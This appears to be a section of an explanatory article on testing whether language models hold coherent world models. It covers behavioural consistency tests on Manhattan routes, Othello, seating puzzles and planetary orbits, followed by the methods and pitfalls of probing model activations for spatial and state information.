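*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) is the closest follow-up to the potemkin study. It had ten models produce material and then judge it, using 12 kinds of test and 491 concepts. The newest models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, date from late 2025. Scores run from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 when judging examples of a concept that it had written as valid and 0.69 for those it had written as invalid, so its answers were inconsistent about 7% and 15% of the time. It scored only 0.13 when it had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and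 then solve it. The 0.13 figure has a large margin of error, and the study doesn't measure whether the models' examples were correct.

Mancoridis and Hitzig also compared these scores with how often each model repeated medical mistakes that doctors had identified. The more self-consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after adjusting for their scores on a medical exam. They estimated that a model with a consistency score 0.2 higher had about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake. This is a correlation across just ten models, and within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes on that concept.

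The correlation was much weaker without one test, in which a model gives a correct answer with an incomplete explanation and then judges its own work. Some of the medical mistakes were similar. When models assessed how urgently a patient needed care, their advice was broadly right but left out safety warnings or the signs that should send the patient for urgent help. A model that approves its own incomplete explanations will look consistent but be bad at catching omissions like these.

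## Reconstructing the world that a model's answers imply

A model's answers can fail to fit any single world even if the model accepts all its own examples and never gives three distances that break the triangle inequality. A tester can check whether the answers fit together by using many of them to reconstruct a world that would make them true. This requires only the model's inputs and outputs, so it also works when the developer doesn't let outsiders see the activations.

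### Two routes to C

Suppose the island has a road running east from A to B, another running north from B to C, and a third running straight from A to C, roughly northeast. A traveller who leaves A and goes "east, north" arrives at C, and so does one who goes "northeast". Both then have the same routes open to them. Either can return to A by going "south, west", but neither can go east, because no road leads east from C.

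If a model accepts "south, west" after "east, north" but rejects it after "northeast", its answers treat C as two different places. A model can also make the opposite mistake. Travellers can go west from B but not from C, so a model that accepts "west" from both has either merged the two towns or given C a road that doesn't exist.

In general, two histories lead to the same state if exactly the same continuations are possible after both. If $L$ is the set of all legal sequences, then $s_1$ and $s_2$ lead to the same state when

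$$s_1x \in L \iff s_2x \in L \quad \text{for every continuation } x.$$

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, concerns finite automata, machines that are always in one of a fixed number of states. Two histories belong to the same group if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. If the number of groups is finite, an automaton with one state per group can tell legal sequences from illegal ones, and no smaller automaton can. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with sequences of 0s and 1s that are legal if they contain an even number of 1s. There are infinitely many sequences, but the automaton needs only two states, because the legal continuations depend only on whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd.

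The theorem lets a tester work out from a model's behaviour alone which states the model distinguishes. She recovers a network of places and moves, without distances. If the island doubled in size, every list of directions would stay the same, so a model could pass this test perfectly and still get the 5 km distance from A to C wrong.

She may also need long continuations. For example, if five villages lie on a straight road running north, a traveller can go north or south from both the second and the third, so the next move doesn't distinguish them. The sequence "south, south" does, because it runs off the end of the road from the second village but not from the third.

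Checking only whether a model's next move is legal is a weak test. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example. In a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. A model that was right about every next move after every history would also be right about all longer continuations, but near-perfect accuracy on next moves guarantees very little about those continuations.

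### Directions around Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues turned the same-state principle into two tests. The *compression* test takes two histories that lead to the same state, has the model generate 30 continuations after one of them, and checks whether the model accepts all 30 after the other. The model accepts a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%. If it rejects any of the 30, it scores 0 for that pair.

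The *distinction* test takes pairs of histories that lead to different states and looks at the shortest continuations that are possible after one history but not the other. Recall is the share of the real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

Researchers trained transformers on routes through a Manhattan street network with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each route was given as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, and the models never saw a map. One model learned from the shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides, another from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third from random walks.

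All three models did very well on the usual measures, but not on the new tests. Between 96% and 99% of their routes for new pairs of endpoints were legal, and 97% of those from the shortest-route model were the shortest possible. A simple readout of the activations recovered the current intersection more than 90% of the time.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
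|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model distinguished places almost perfectly but failed half the time to treat two routes to the same place alike. Even rare errors could explain the second result. If the 30 continuations averaged 50 turns each, one disagreement in about 2,200 turns would be enough to produce the compression score of 0.50. Lowering the threshold from 1% to 0.01% raised that score to 0.79, while the distinction scores stayed at 0.97 or above. At one in a million, compression reached 0.99, but recall fell to 0.11 because the model then accepted almost anything. No threshold gave a perfect result, though 0.01% came fairly close. The two shortest-route models did badly on distinction at every threshold.

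### Impossible streets

The researchers also drew the map that each model's routes implied. They asked each model for routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections. They started with a map that had the intersections in their true positions but no streets. An algorithm then followed each route from its origin. If a step matched a real street, the algorithm drew that street. Otherwise, it invented one, usually up to half a mile long, leading to the intersection that fit the most later steps.

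On the maps, some streets labelled "northwest" ran east, and others would have needed flyovers. The Harvard Gazette reports that the model also jumped across Central Park, and quotes Vafa as saying it was "essentially reconstructing the map every time you take a turn".

The map in the body of the paper comes from the random-walk model, which did best on the other tests. About 20% of its routes between the random pairs were illegal. To check whether occasional errors could explain the strange streets, the researchers took correct routes and changed a direction in the same proportion of them. The resulting map was much closer to the real one.

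This comparison rules out isolated slips, but not a model that loses track of where it is. Such a model might give several directions in a row that would be right a block away, and the algorithm would draw a false street for each. That would fit Beckmann and colleagues' finding that a taxi model had an accurate map but tracked its position badly. A reconstruction from behaviour reflects both the map and how the model uses it, so it can't show which went wrong.

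### Forced detours

To see whether these failures matter in practice, Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced a model's choice with a random legal one while it was giving directions. The probability of replacement was the same at every turn, and the destination always remained reachable. The table gives the share of routes that were still legal.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
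|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest routes averaged about 39 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 68% of such routes would have no detour, and the shortest-route model completed 69%. This suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make the model fail to complete a route.

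That model was trained only on shortest routes, so a detour put it in a situation unlike any in its training. Its collapse is strong evidence against the claim that it can use a street map to drive anywhere in Manhattan, but much weaker evidence against a claim limited to undisturbed shortest routes. The random-walk model handled detours very well despite its absurd reconstructed map, so the map was a poor guide to the model's robustness.

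Later work suggests that some of the failures came from how the models were trained. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used six passes through the data on this benchmark, compared with one for the original random-walk model, because performance generally hadn't levelled off after one. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict several directions at once, which makes the activations more similar for histories that share a future. In a small example with the routes A–C–E and B–D–E, this method also strengthened a step from A to D that never occurred in the data. Adding a constraint that tied predictions to the model's later activations produced more legal routes and better resistance to disturbances.

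### Othello and seating plans

The contrast between kinds of training data was even sharper for Othello, a board game played with pieces on an eight-by-eight board. A model trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures. A model trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on distinction recall. When the researchers replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, the synthetic-game model still produced legal games 97% of the time, compared with 5% for the championship-game model.

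The compression score of zero is hard to interpret, because a model trained on championship games may give a move a low probability either because it is illegal or because no champion would play it. Two openings that reach the same board can also reveal different things about who is playing, and therefore about what they will do next. The detour result doesn't have this problem, since a model with an accurate representation of the board should not choose an illegal move.

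The 2024 study tested large language models only on seating puzzles with three people and three seats. In these puzzles, a state is the set of seating plans that fit all the clues so far. For the compression test, the researchers gave a model two differently worded sets of clues that left the same plans open, and asked under each set whether each of five further statements was possible. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement, but it scored only 0.21 on compression. If disagreements between its two sets of answers were independent across statements, it gave inconsistent answers on about 27% of the statements ($0.73^5 \approx 0.21$). The best compression score was 0.53, for Qwen 1.5 (110B).

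These models are now old, but the procedure is still easy to apply to a chatbot because it needs only prompts. A tester could describe one route to C in one conversation and the other route in another, then ask in both which towns the traveller can reach next.

### Orbits without forces

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model uses the true states when it learns something new from a few examples. Suppose we train the island model to answer "1" after "east, north" and then give it "northeast". If the model generalises by place, it will answer "1" again.

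For worlds with a finite number of states, the researchers assign each state a 0 or a 1 at random, train the model briefly on 100 labelled examples, and have it predict the labels of other histories. They repeat this for 100 different labellings. Histories that lead to the same state should always get the same label, and histories that lead to different states should often get different ones. The researchers call this an inductive bias probe because, unlike an ordinary probe, which reads the model's activations, it measures which patterns the model tends to learn when several fit the data.

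Their main experiment was about planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of the next positions were almost perfect ($R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). The simulations followed Newton's law of gravitation,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $F$ is the force between two bodies, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The researchers then trained the model further to output the forces on the planets of our own solar system, supplying the correct force at 1% of the positions. Its predictions for the other positions were poor.

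They repeated this for the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the model's predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas, all nonsensical. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include the distance. For comparison, the researchers used a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities and copied the forces from the two most similar known cases. The program recovered Newton's law from this method's predictions all five times, so the examples contained enough information to find the law.

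These results suggest that the predicted forces followed no simple law. A search for a formula will always return something, so the five formulas don't show that the model contained five laws of gravity. The model may still have had a valid representation of orbits, since Kepler's ellipses predict planets' positions without using forces.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why the force was missing. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it started with no information that symbol 3,500 was next to symbol 3,501. Even after training, a linear formula recovered the coordinates from these symbols' embeddings with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. A model with such a distorted representation of position will struggle to compute distances, let alone forces.

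Liu and colleagues instead gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that it learned to recover from its own errors. When the model was given 100 earlier positions, its activations encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2 \approx 0.998$) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it was given only the last two positions, its activations encoded the force better than the ellipse, with an $R^2$ of about 0.999 for the force. The model given 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately.

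Transformers can therefore learn forces from orbits. But this version of the problem was easier, because the sun always had the same mass and the force on a planet of a given mass depended only on its position. The evidence also comes from reading activations, so it doesn't show that the model would pass the original test, in which it has to predict forces from a few examples using what it has learned.

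The 2025 study also tested the road with five villages, as a line with five positions. The transformer always made legal moves. But on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1, it scored only 0.48 for treating the same position alike and 0.68 for telling positions apart. In Othello, training on games made the transformer no better at treating the same board alike (0.70, against 0.71 for an untrained network) and worse at telling boards apart (0.62, against 0.84). The trained transformer tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves.

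Yet when the researchers trained both networks to predict which player had more pieces on the board, the one that had learned Othello was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%. The Othello network had evidently learned a good deal about the board that the test with random labels didn't detect.

In a small final experiment, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor. Within one system the masses don't change, so the force times the squared distance is constant, which is enough to calculate every answer. These models could surely have stated Newton's law, so this looks like another case of being able to state a principle but failing to apply it, though the prompt didn't mention that the numbers were forces, and there were only five solar systems.

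### A known world and a good enough map

All these tests require somebody to specify the true world first. A computer can list the roughly 21 million states of the Manhattan example, each a current intersection and a destination, but nobody can list the states of an economy or a friendship. The 2024 tests also require the world to be a finite automaton, although Vafa and colleagues expect the basic idea to apply to other cases.

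Testers can make mistakes about even a simple world. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested whether large language models would refuse to evaluate chess positions that break the rules, such as one with two white kings. Refusal rates ranged from 44.2% to 96.0%. But only 25 of the 81 positions in one supposedly illegal group contained the kind of check that would have made them illegal, so a model that evaluated the other 56 may have been right to do so.

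Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, use a test that needs only a list of the legal moves at each point, without the probability threshold. They had a program play chess against a model, always choosing the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply. Each of the 24 models they tested made at least one illegal move. One model, trained on ten million random games, made an illegal move in 67% of games against an opponent that moved at random and in 97% against this program. An illegal move proves that a model isn't fully reliable, but it doesn't measure how much of the game the model represents correctly.

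A common reply to all these failures is that a map only has to be good enough for its task. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) calls two states of the world linguistically equivalent if they would lead to the same text in every context. A model trained only on text cannot tell such states apart. If everything ever written about the island gave only distances, the island and its mirror image would be linguistically equivalent. Similarly, an Othello model that merges boards with the same legal moves still keeps the information it needs for its next move. Because a transformer has access to the whole game at every turn, it can work out the following move afresh.

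This defence works well for a model whose task stays the same. Stratos Idreos, a computer scientist at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette that specialised models may one day find cures for rare diseases without knowing what disease is. But the defence does little to support a claim that a model understands Manhattan, because roadworks are an ordinary part of driving there.

A world model is an internal representation that preserves the relations of some domain and guides behaviour in it. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent which does well enough on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned one, in the form of an accurate predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be extracted from the agent's choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents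 that see only part of their environment or act partly at random. The theorem doesn't settle whether any particular language model has a world model, because someone still has to show that it performs well enough on varied goals, and the shortest-route taxi model clearly didn't perform that well.

### From small models to large ones

The Manhattan and orbit models learned only from routes and orbits, and the largest had 1.5 billion weights. A large general model's training data also includes street maps described in words, travel guides and physics textbooks, so it may represent a city in ways that a small model can't. But the random-walk model learned from 91 million routes through a single borough, and general models have probably been trained on far less data about the layout of an ordinary town.

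Experiments with somewhat larger models partly support both sides. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) trained a general language model with nine billion weights to solve planning problems, such as stacking blocks in a given order. As in the Manhattan experiment, the model generally learned more about the rules from plans made of random legal actions than from efficient plans. Some of the trained models gave legal and illegal actions similar probabilities even though their activations separated the two. A test of outputs alone can therefore underestimate what a model represents.

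More training on typical examples may hide the problem. In *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark with ten million games, models had to report the full position after every move. They quickly approached the maximum score on real games but continued to make errors on games made of random legal moves. A test of whether a model follows the rules should include legal situations that nobody would normally produce.

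A tester can also ask the newest models to describe the implied world directly. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) had five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, write formal descriptions of games that a computer could run. Of the 134 descriptions that passed the basic checks, only 28 matched the reference exactly, mostly because the models had added structure. Such a description is still only stated knowledge, so the tester would have to compare its predictions with the model's answers in ordinary use.

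A model's answer can differ from the reference without being wrong. On some games, all five models differed from it, probably because there were several reasonable ways to describe the game. In more open-ended situations, 10 of the 11 worlds Claude wrote involved chance, compared with 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.

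## Reading a representation with probes

A model can represent more information than its answers reveal. For example, the planning models' activations separated legal actions from illegal ones better than their outputs did. Researchers look for such information with a *probe*, a small separate model trained to predict a property of the target from the original model's activations.

### Fitting a probe to the island

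To build a probe for the island, a tester runs each town's name through the model and records the activations at one layer, usually at the name's last token. She labels each recording with the town's true coordinates and sets some towns aside. Using the remaining towns, she fits a formula that predicts coordinates from activations, then tests it on the towns she set aside.

A *linear* probe uses a weighted sum. If $A$ is a table with one row of activations per town, and $Y$ is a table of the towns' coordinates, the probe's weights are

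$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2 = (A^T A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^T Y.$$

The first term is the total squared error of the predicted coordinates. The second penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. To predict a new town's coordinates, the tester multiplies the town's activations by $\hat W$.

Suppose a layer had only two activations, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and they were (0,0) for A, (3,3) for B and (7,−1) for C. These don't look like coordinates, but with $\lambda = 0$ the formula finds

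$$\text{east} = \tfrac12 h_1 + \tfrac12 h_2, \qquad \text{north} = \tfrac12 h_1 - \tfrac12 h_2,$$

which puts all three towns exactly where they belong. The real test is town D, 4 km north of A, which the tester set aside. If its activations are (4,−4), the probe gives (0,4), which is right. If the model has only an arbitrary label for D, such as (1,2), the probe gives (1.5,−0.5), nearly 5 km away. With $\lambda = 1$, the probe would miss D by about 270 metres even in the good case.

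Real layers have thousands of activations, each with its own weight. With only three towns, some set of weights will almost always fit perfectly, whatever the activations are, so a good fit to the training towns is not evidence that the activations encode the information being probed for. The penalty usually helps the formula work on new towns because it discourages large weights that happen to fit the training towns.

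For numbers such as coordinates, researchers usually report

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat y)^2}{\sum (y - \bar y)^2},$$

where $y$ is the true value for a case set aside, $\hat y$ the probe's prediction and $\bar y$ the average. A perfect probe scores 1. A probe that gives every town the average position scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

### Othello boards

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to predict legal moves in Othello from lists of earlier moves. Players take turns placing discs, and each new disc flips any line of opposing discs between it and another of the player's discs. The training data included neither the board nor the rules. After training on 20 million random games, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. A second model, trained on games that used only three of the four possible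 opening moves, was wrong only 0.02% of the time, which shows that the accuracy did not come simply from memorising games.

The researchers then trained probes to tell whether each of the 64 squares was empty, black or white. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than their 27% error on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, reduced the error to 1.7%, compared with about 26% on the random network.

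Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe could read the board from the model, which had seemed to hold it in a more complicated form. The probe worked when they replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", meaning the discs of the player about to move and those of the opponent. On the same model, linear probes were right 99.6% of the time with these labels and about 75% with black and white. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76% of the time, so the black-and-white probe had apparently learned very little about colour.

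A little algebra explains the difference. Let $m$ be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $s$ be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when $m$ and $s$ have the same sign. To identify black discs, a linear probe would need a sum $am + bs + c$ that is positive for (1,1) and (−1,−1) and negative for (1,−1) and (−1,1). The first two sums add to $2c$, so $c$ must be positive. The other two also add to $2c$, so $c$ must be negative, and no weights can meet both conditions.

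*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) notes that researchers have found linear representations of the Othello board even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes training seven families of models on Othello, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. It raises the possibility that the probing method produced some of the earlier evidence for an internal board, but also reports supporting evidence that it describes as more direct.

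### Places and dates

Researchers can compare a game-playing model's activations with an exact board, but a general language model learns about the world from messy text. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 39,585 places around the world through the Llama-2 models and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. They did the same for places in the United States and in New York City, and used other probes to predict when historical figures died, when songs, films and books came out, and when the *New York Times* published headlines.

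For the largest model, with 70 billion weights, $R^2$ was 0.91 for places worldwide, 0.86 for the United States and 0.84 for years of death. It was only 0.36 for New York, where many of the places were obscure. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Asking the model where a place was and then giving its name made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name made the probe noticeably worse.

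These results made a map inside the model seem plausible, though high accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the information.

### Objects that move

The newest experiments test whether models keep track of a situation as it changes. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used short texts about seven boxes. Each text lists what is in each box, describes objects being added, removed or moved, and ends with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". They trained one set of probes to predict which box each object was in, and another to predict only whether an object was in the box named in the last sentence. Both sets read the activations at the final "the".

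In CodeLlama-13B, the probes for all the boxes were right less than 30% of the time about objects the text had mentioned, compared with about 12% for guessing. The probes for the box in question were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the information it needs once the question is clear, rather than updating a list of all the boxes as it reads. The Othello model is different, perhaps because predicting every move requires most of the board.

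A more powerful probe can make the model's record look much more complete. Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, used simple stories in which people walk between rooms, pick things up and put them down. If Mary picks up a football and walks to the garden, the reader has to infer that the football is in the garden too. From activations recorded at the end of each sentence in Qwen2.5-7B, a linear probe located the objects correctly 42.0% of the time. A more elaborate decoder was correct 98.1% of the time, and located every object correctly from start to finish in 82.8% of the stories.

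That decoder predicted where each person was and who held each object, carried those predictions from one sentence to the next, and applied a built-in rule that a held object is wherever its holder is. A nonlinear version that worked the same way but didn't carry predictions between sentences scored 46.2%. The activations might therefore contain little more than what had just happened, such as "Mary went to the garden", and the decoder might have combined these events itself. Liu's result shows that a decoder can reconstruct the story from the activations, but the model may not have done so itself.

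*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used nonlinear probes to recover a map of the grid that an agent was navigating. On 11-by-11 grids, the nonlinear probes correctly identified 75.7% of the cells, compared with 39.1% for linear probes. The recovered map was less accurate after the agent had reasoned about its move than before.

Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, trained three language models to describe places in Los Angeles and London from Airbnb listings, leaving out whole areas of each city. Giving the models coordinates as text worked best for recalling places in the training data, but a continuous numerical encoding of the location worked better in the left-out areas. Probing revealed patterns consistent with a more spatial organisation, but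 the success in the left-out areas is stronger evidence of one, because a probe that only recovered the location could be reading back the model's input.

### When the probe does the work

A probe can succeed by learning to compute a property that the network doesn't represent. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how this could happen in Othello. If the network's activations recorded only the list of moves, a powerful enough probe could learn the rules during its own training, replay the game and output the board state.

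Comparison with a random network helps to rule out the possibility that the probe itself works out the board from the moves. A random network also preserves some information about the moves, but Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes recovered the board poorly from it. Nanda and colleagues' result is even better evidence, because their probe computes only a weighted sum, which is much too simple to replay a game of Othello.

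Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a more general check. They studied probes that read a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. Nothing about language predicts these labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which label. They defined

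$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe predicted parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the random labels with 71.2%, which gives a selectivity of 26.0. A nonlinear probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Because it learned the random labels almost as well as the parts of speech, its high accuracy was weak evidence of what ELMo represents. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its part-of-speech accuracy by only 0.1 points.

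Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one seems to represent a property best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which makes it easier for the probe to memorise.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises this measure, pointing out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always has the same label in the control task. The two tasks are therefore different in kind, and the best possible model for the control task only memorises. The difference between the scores on the two tasks is a useful warning about a probe, but it does not measure how much the model represents.

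The equivalent control for the island would be to shuffle the coordinates among the towns. If the tester always uses new towns, the probe can't do well on shuffled coordinates, because memorising where A, B and C are supposed to be doesn't help with D. Hewitt and Liang's check matters most when the same items appear in training and testing. Testing on new towns rules out memorisation, but the probe might still work out a town's position from something other than a map.

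### Information that comes with the words

The words people use about a place are good clues to where it is. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's tests on static word vectors, which are lists of numbers that summarise which other words a word tends to occur with. A word's vector is the same in every sentence and involves no processing of the surrounding text. For a name of several words, Barenholtz averaged the words' vectors. Another set, from Wikipedia2Vec, had one vector for each Wikipedia article, so it distinguished places and people that share a name.

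The table gives results for the places and historical figures that had a Wikipedia2Vec vector. Ordering within countries is measured by a correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| What the probe reads | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Ordering by latitude within countries | Median error | $R^2$, year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
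| Wikipedia2Vec article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 | 758 km | 0.82 |

Words that don't describe location can still be very indirect clues to where a place is. The names of places further east had vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising", while western places were closer to American universities and southern ones to words such as "dengue".

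Llama-2 still did better than the static vectors, especially on median error, and the article vectors had the advantage of already being matched to the right place or person. But most of Llama-2's lead came from putting places in the right country. A formula that takes each place's correct country and predicts that country's average position had an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Those scores are higher than any probe's, even though the formula has no information about where places are within a country.

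The same problem affects probes for other properties. In one of Barenholtz's tests, an AI wrote stories about 12 emotions without naming them or using direct synonyms. Banning the word "grief" doesn't remove the other words that usually appear with it, so averaged word vectors identified the right emotion 41–51% of the time, compared with about 8% for a random guess.

Barenholtz concludes that high probe accuracy can't show whether a model has a map or only word associations, and that researchers should report how well static vectors do on the same test. This doesn't rule out a map in language models. Word associations reflect geography because geography affects what people write, and a model could use them to build a map. For a model with a good map of one country, a probe tested only within that country would be much more informative.

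### Countries or coordinates

A probe can also detect a property that is only correlated with the one it was trained to predict. Gurnee and Tegmark worried that Llama-2 might have a separate yes-or-no feature for each country. A linear probe could multiply each feature by the latitude of that country's centre and add up the results, which would give every town in a country the same latitude. The model would then represent which country a town is in, and the probe would have learned where the countries are from its labels.

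To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out at a time. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. For the largest model, leaving out the place's country raised this share from 7% to 16%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The probe tended to put left-out countries in the right direction relative to others, but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model had learned geographic features and that the probe had memorised how to convert them into latitude and longitude. They acknowledged that yes-or-no features for larger regions could have produced the same result.

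Barenholtz left whole continents out of the training data. Every representation, including Llama-2's, now gave an $R^2$ below 0, so the probes did worse than if they had placed everything at the left-out places' average position. This counts against a simple linear map of the whole world, but a real map can fail such a test too. Suppose the tester trains her probe only on A and B, which both lie on the coast. The probe can't learn from them how the activations encode north. With a very small penalty, the formula gives (3,0) for C, which has the correct east coordinate but the wrong north coordinate, even though the activations contain both. Leaving out one continent is less extreme because the remaining ones still vary in both latitude and longitude, so failure there is harder to explain this way.

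To tell two properties apart, a tester needs cases where they differ. In the earlier example, each town's number of churches matched its east coordinate, so a town that broke this pattern would show which of the two the probe was reading.

### When a probe fails

A probe can score low because it uses the wrong labels, as the black-and-white probes did, or too simple a formula, as the linear probes of the agent's grid did. On the island, a model might store each town as a distance and a compass direction from A. C would be 5 km away at about 37° east of north. Its east coordinate is $5 \sin 37°$, or about 3 km, but no single weighted sum of distance and angle gives the correct east coordinate for every town. A linear probe could therefore do badly on a model that locates every town perfectly.

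The information may also be somewhere else in the network. Gurnee and Tegmark predicted the dates of headlines better from the activations at a full stop added to the end than from those at the last word, possibly because models use full stops to store a summary of the sentence. A probe can also fail because it was trained on too few examples. Liu's best decoder that used one sentence's activations at a time was 98.1% accurate when trained on 2,800 stories, but 81.5% accurate when trained on 280. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out that a probe's score depends on the probe and its training data, as well as on the model.

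A probe's failure is more informative when similar probes succeed at the same position. From the final "the", Tang and colleagues could read which objects the text had mentioned and which were in the box being asked about, but not which box each object was in. They also tried other tokens in the question and the full stop before it, and "the" worked best. Their choice of token is therefore unlikely to explain the failure, and the results are good evidence that those positions don't hold a linearly readable list of every box's contents. They don't rule out a nonlinear record or one spread over several tokens.

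### A horse, or a cow at night

Even a perfect probe does not establish what the state it reads represents. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue, applies an old philosophical problem to research on neural networks. Suppose a state in someone's brain is active whenever they see a horse, and also when they see a cow through the window at night. The state could represent "horse" and sometimes be wrong, or it could represent "horse or cow at night" and always be right.

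A tester can't use probe accuracy to decide whether a state represents "horse" or "horse or cow at night". Suppose she has 1,000 pictures, of which 480 show horses and 20 show cows at night, and the state is active for exactly those 500. The state matches her labels 98% of the time if she labels the pictures "horse" or "not horse", and every time if she changes the first label to "horse or cow at night". Choosing the label that fits best would always favour the description on which the model makes no mistakes.

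This matters for validity because a representation is accurate only relative to what it represents. Suppose a probe reads C's position from a model's internal state as (3,5), when C is actually at (3,4). If the state represents C's position, the model is wrong. But if a popular guidebook put C at (3,5), the state might accurately represent the guidebook's claim. The tester knows that (3,5) doesn't match the island, but she can't conclude that the model has made a mistake until she knows which of these the state represents.

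### Causes, functions and structure

One approach looks at what activates the state. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that something is true only if, given the state, it is certain to be true. On that definition alone, a state that responds to horses, and also to cows at night, can never carry the false information that there is a horse. Dennis Stampe suggested looking at what would cause the state under optimal conditions, such as daylight. This allows the state to be wrong about a cow at night, but applying his account to a language model requires saying which conditions are optimal for the model.

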